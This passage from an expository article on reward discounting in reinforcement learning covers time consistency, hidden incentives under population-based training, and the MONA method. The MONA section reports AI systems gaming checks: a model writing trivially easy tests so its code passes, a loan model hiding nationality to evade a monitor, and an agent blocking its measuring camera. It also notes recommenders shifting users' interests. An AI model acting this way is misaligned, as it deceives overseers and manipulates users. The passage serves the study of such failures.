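|---|---|---|
| Low | Stay forever | 100 |
| Middle | Stay forever | 0 |
| Middle | Jump down now | 80 |
| Middle | Wait one step, then jump down | 70 |
| High | Stay forever | 50 |
| High | Jump down twice, starting now | 70 |
| High | Wait one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

Suppose that the planner uses one γ and one state per path. Waiting on the middle path and then jumping is worth 70, and it consists of one step's reward plus γ × 80. The reward per step on the middle path must therefore be 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, the reward on the high path must be 60 − 70γ. Staying forever is worth the reward per step divided by 1−γ, so the difference between the two paths is

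(70 − 80γ)/(1−γ) − (60 − 70γ)/(1−γ) = 10

The middle path comes out 10 better than the high path at every γ, although the designer considers it 50 worse.

The paper then derives from seven axioms the form a rational goal must take. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The other three require that actions the agent will never have the chance to take don't matter, that a preference between two plans is the same before and after the step leading up to them, and that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Under these axioms, the value of an action is an immediate reward plus Γ(s,a) times the expected value of what follows, where Γ can vary with the state and action. The cliff values satisfy the axioms. For example, the high path can have a reward of 25 per step and a Γ of 0.5, so staying there is worth 25/(1−0.5) = 50.

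Γ can even be larger than 1, as long as the product of successive discounts still shrinks toward zero on average. Suppose the agent trips half the time on the high path and slides down to the middle one, from which it jumps down for a value of 80. With Γ = 1.2 on the high path, the value U of trying to stay there satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5.

How much this matters depends on how good the planner is. The paper proves that for any γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy the right value. Only the values of worse policies can be wrong, so a planner that finds the optimal policy loses nothing. On the cliff, the best plan from the high path is to immediately jump down twice, and a planner with a fixed γ finds it. But if it had to choose between staying on the high path and moving to the middle one for good, it would choose the middle, even though the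 designer prefers the high path.

Writing down that reward function is also hard, because the formula uses the optimal values. At γ = 0, the reward for each action is its optimal long-term value, so the designer must solve the whole problem before specifying the reward. The designer could instead keep γ fixed and let the reward depend on how long the agent has been on its path. This can reproduce the cliff values but needs many more states.

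### Plans that stay the same

Another option is to discount a reward k steps away by a function of k other than γ^k. This can make an agent abandon its plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Someone with these preferences plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 takes the $100 instead.

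An agent is time-consistent if it never switches its preference between two rewards just because time has passed. Let w(k) be the weight of a reward k days away. The weight of day 31 relative to day 30 is w(31)/w(30) today and w(1)/w(0) once day 30 arrives. If these ratios differ, the agent will switch its preference for some pair of rewards on those days. To prevent this for every pair of days, each extra day of delay must multiply the weight by the same number, γ. Geometric discounting is therefore the only time-consistent choice if the weights depend on delay alone, as the economist Robert Strotz first showed in 1955.

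A common alternative in practice is a window of fixed length, in which the agent counts the next few rewards fully and ignores the rest. Lattimore and Hutter's example is much like Hutter's lazy agent, with a single reward that grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on until the agent collects it. The table compares an agent that counts only the current step and the next with one that discounts by γ = 0.9:

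| Step | Reward for collecting now | Reward at the next step | Two-step window | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | Waits | Waits (0.667 counts as 0.600) |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | Waits | Waits (0.750 counts as 0.675) |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.800 | Waits | Collects (0.800 counts as 0.720) |
| 100 | 0.9901 | 0.9902 | Waits | Already finished |

The agent with the window never collects, while the discounting agent plans from the beginning to collect at step 3 and does so.

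The agent with the window changes its plan because it ignores step 3 completely at step 1 but gives it full weight at step 2, not because it is impatient. A fixed end date avoids the problem, because the agent then collects at the last step. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) uses a fixed lifetime for this reason. But the designer has to know the lifetime in advance, and as *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out, how long people are willing to run an agent often depends on how well it does.

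Simulations show the same behaviour under hyperbolic discounting, where a reward k steps away has weight 1/(1+κk). In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017), an agent could take a small reward at once or leave to collect a better one later. At κ = 1.8, it took the small reward on every step while always planning to leave on the next one. It was consistent at every other value of κ tested, and agents with geometric discounting were always consistent.

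Lattimore and Hutter note that serious trouble of this kind seems rare in game-playing programs, even though many search to a fixed depth, probably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. Maintenance, saving and research look more like their example, since delaying the work by one more step is often advantageous.

State-dependent discount factors don't cause this problem. Each factor belongs to a particular transition, so the relative weights of later rewards stay the same as the agent moves along. Raising γ as data accumulate does change the agent's plans, but if the evaluation factor is higher than the planner's, the new plans are usually closer to what the designer wanted.

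### Does a short training horizon produce short-term goals?

Some designers want an agent that ignores the long run. For instance, a recommender system could change its users' tastes to make them easier to predict, and a designer might hope to prevent this by training it with γ = 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether such learners disregard the later effects of their actions.

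One test has an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. At every step, defecting gives a higher immediate reward, but cooperating raises the reward at the next step. With γ = 0, the agent should always defect. Simple learning algorithms did, but Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate.

A likely reason is that the agent confuses the effects of its current action with those of its previous one. Suppose defecting adds 1 to the current reward and having cooperated at the previous step adds 3. An agent that repeats the same action gets 3 per step while cooperating and 1 while defecting. If it can't observe its previous action, cooperating will appear from its records to give the higher immediate reward, although defecting does.

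Failures were more common when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Each learner still maximizes its immediate reward. But the method compares learners after many steps, so it favours those whose earlier actions happened to improve their later rewards.

The effect also appeared in a prediction task with no discount factor. The learner's best guess for one quantity was 0. Guessing above 0.5 added at least 0.25 to its squared error, but made another quantity easier to predict at the next step. Ordinary training taught the learner to guess 0, but population-based training often didn't. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained with the population-based method changed their users' interests earlier, faster and more than those trained the ordinary way.

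Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it never experienced the consequences of its own actions. The method worked in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

So γ = 0 in the update rule doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent if some other part of the training rewards long-run results. Choosing among short-horizon agents by their long-run score, as recommended at the start of this section, is one way of rewarding those results. This helps a designer who wants a long-term goal and can't plan for it directly, but it defeats the purpose of a short horizon chosen for safety.

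### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, choose γ = 0 for safety and then restore the agent's foresight by other means. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses several steps to get a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their agent maximizes only

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer must judge the action without seeing how it turns out.

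This has the same form as the heuristic method with λ = 0, but the purpose is different. Cheng and colleagues treat errors in the heuristic as a defect and phase the heuristic out. MONA intentionally uses the overseer's judgment as a limit, so that the agent learns only long-term strategies that make sense to the overseer. In the corridor, an approval of 0.06 for each step to the right is enough to make the agent walk, because staying earns 0.05. If the overseer doesn't know of anything worth having at the far end, the agent never goes there.

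Farquhar and colleagues prove that their MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner does. They tested this on a language model that first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The model received one reward for valid and correct tests and another if its program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests so easy that almost any program would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did poorly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA-trained model had a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs, averaged over ten runs.

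They found the same contrast in two other settings. In one, a model judging loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes to get past a monitor. In the other, an agent in a small grid blocked the camera that measured its performance. Noisy approval still worked well, but when approval depended on actual outcomes, the agent could again learn multi-step hacks, even with γ = 0. This fits what Krueger and colleagues found about selection.

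The language-model tests had only two steps per episode, so they provide limited evidence about long tasks. The method doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by persuading the overseer that a useless action is a good one. It can also reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who shared the players' first impression would have disapproved of the move, and the agent wouldn't have learned to play it.

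An agent may also plan for the long term even without an incentive to do so. Language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model might pursue reward hacks because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training. A designer who trains with γ = 0 therefore knows what that stage of training rewards, but still has to test what the agent does over many steps.
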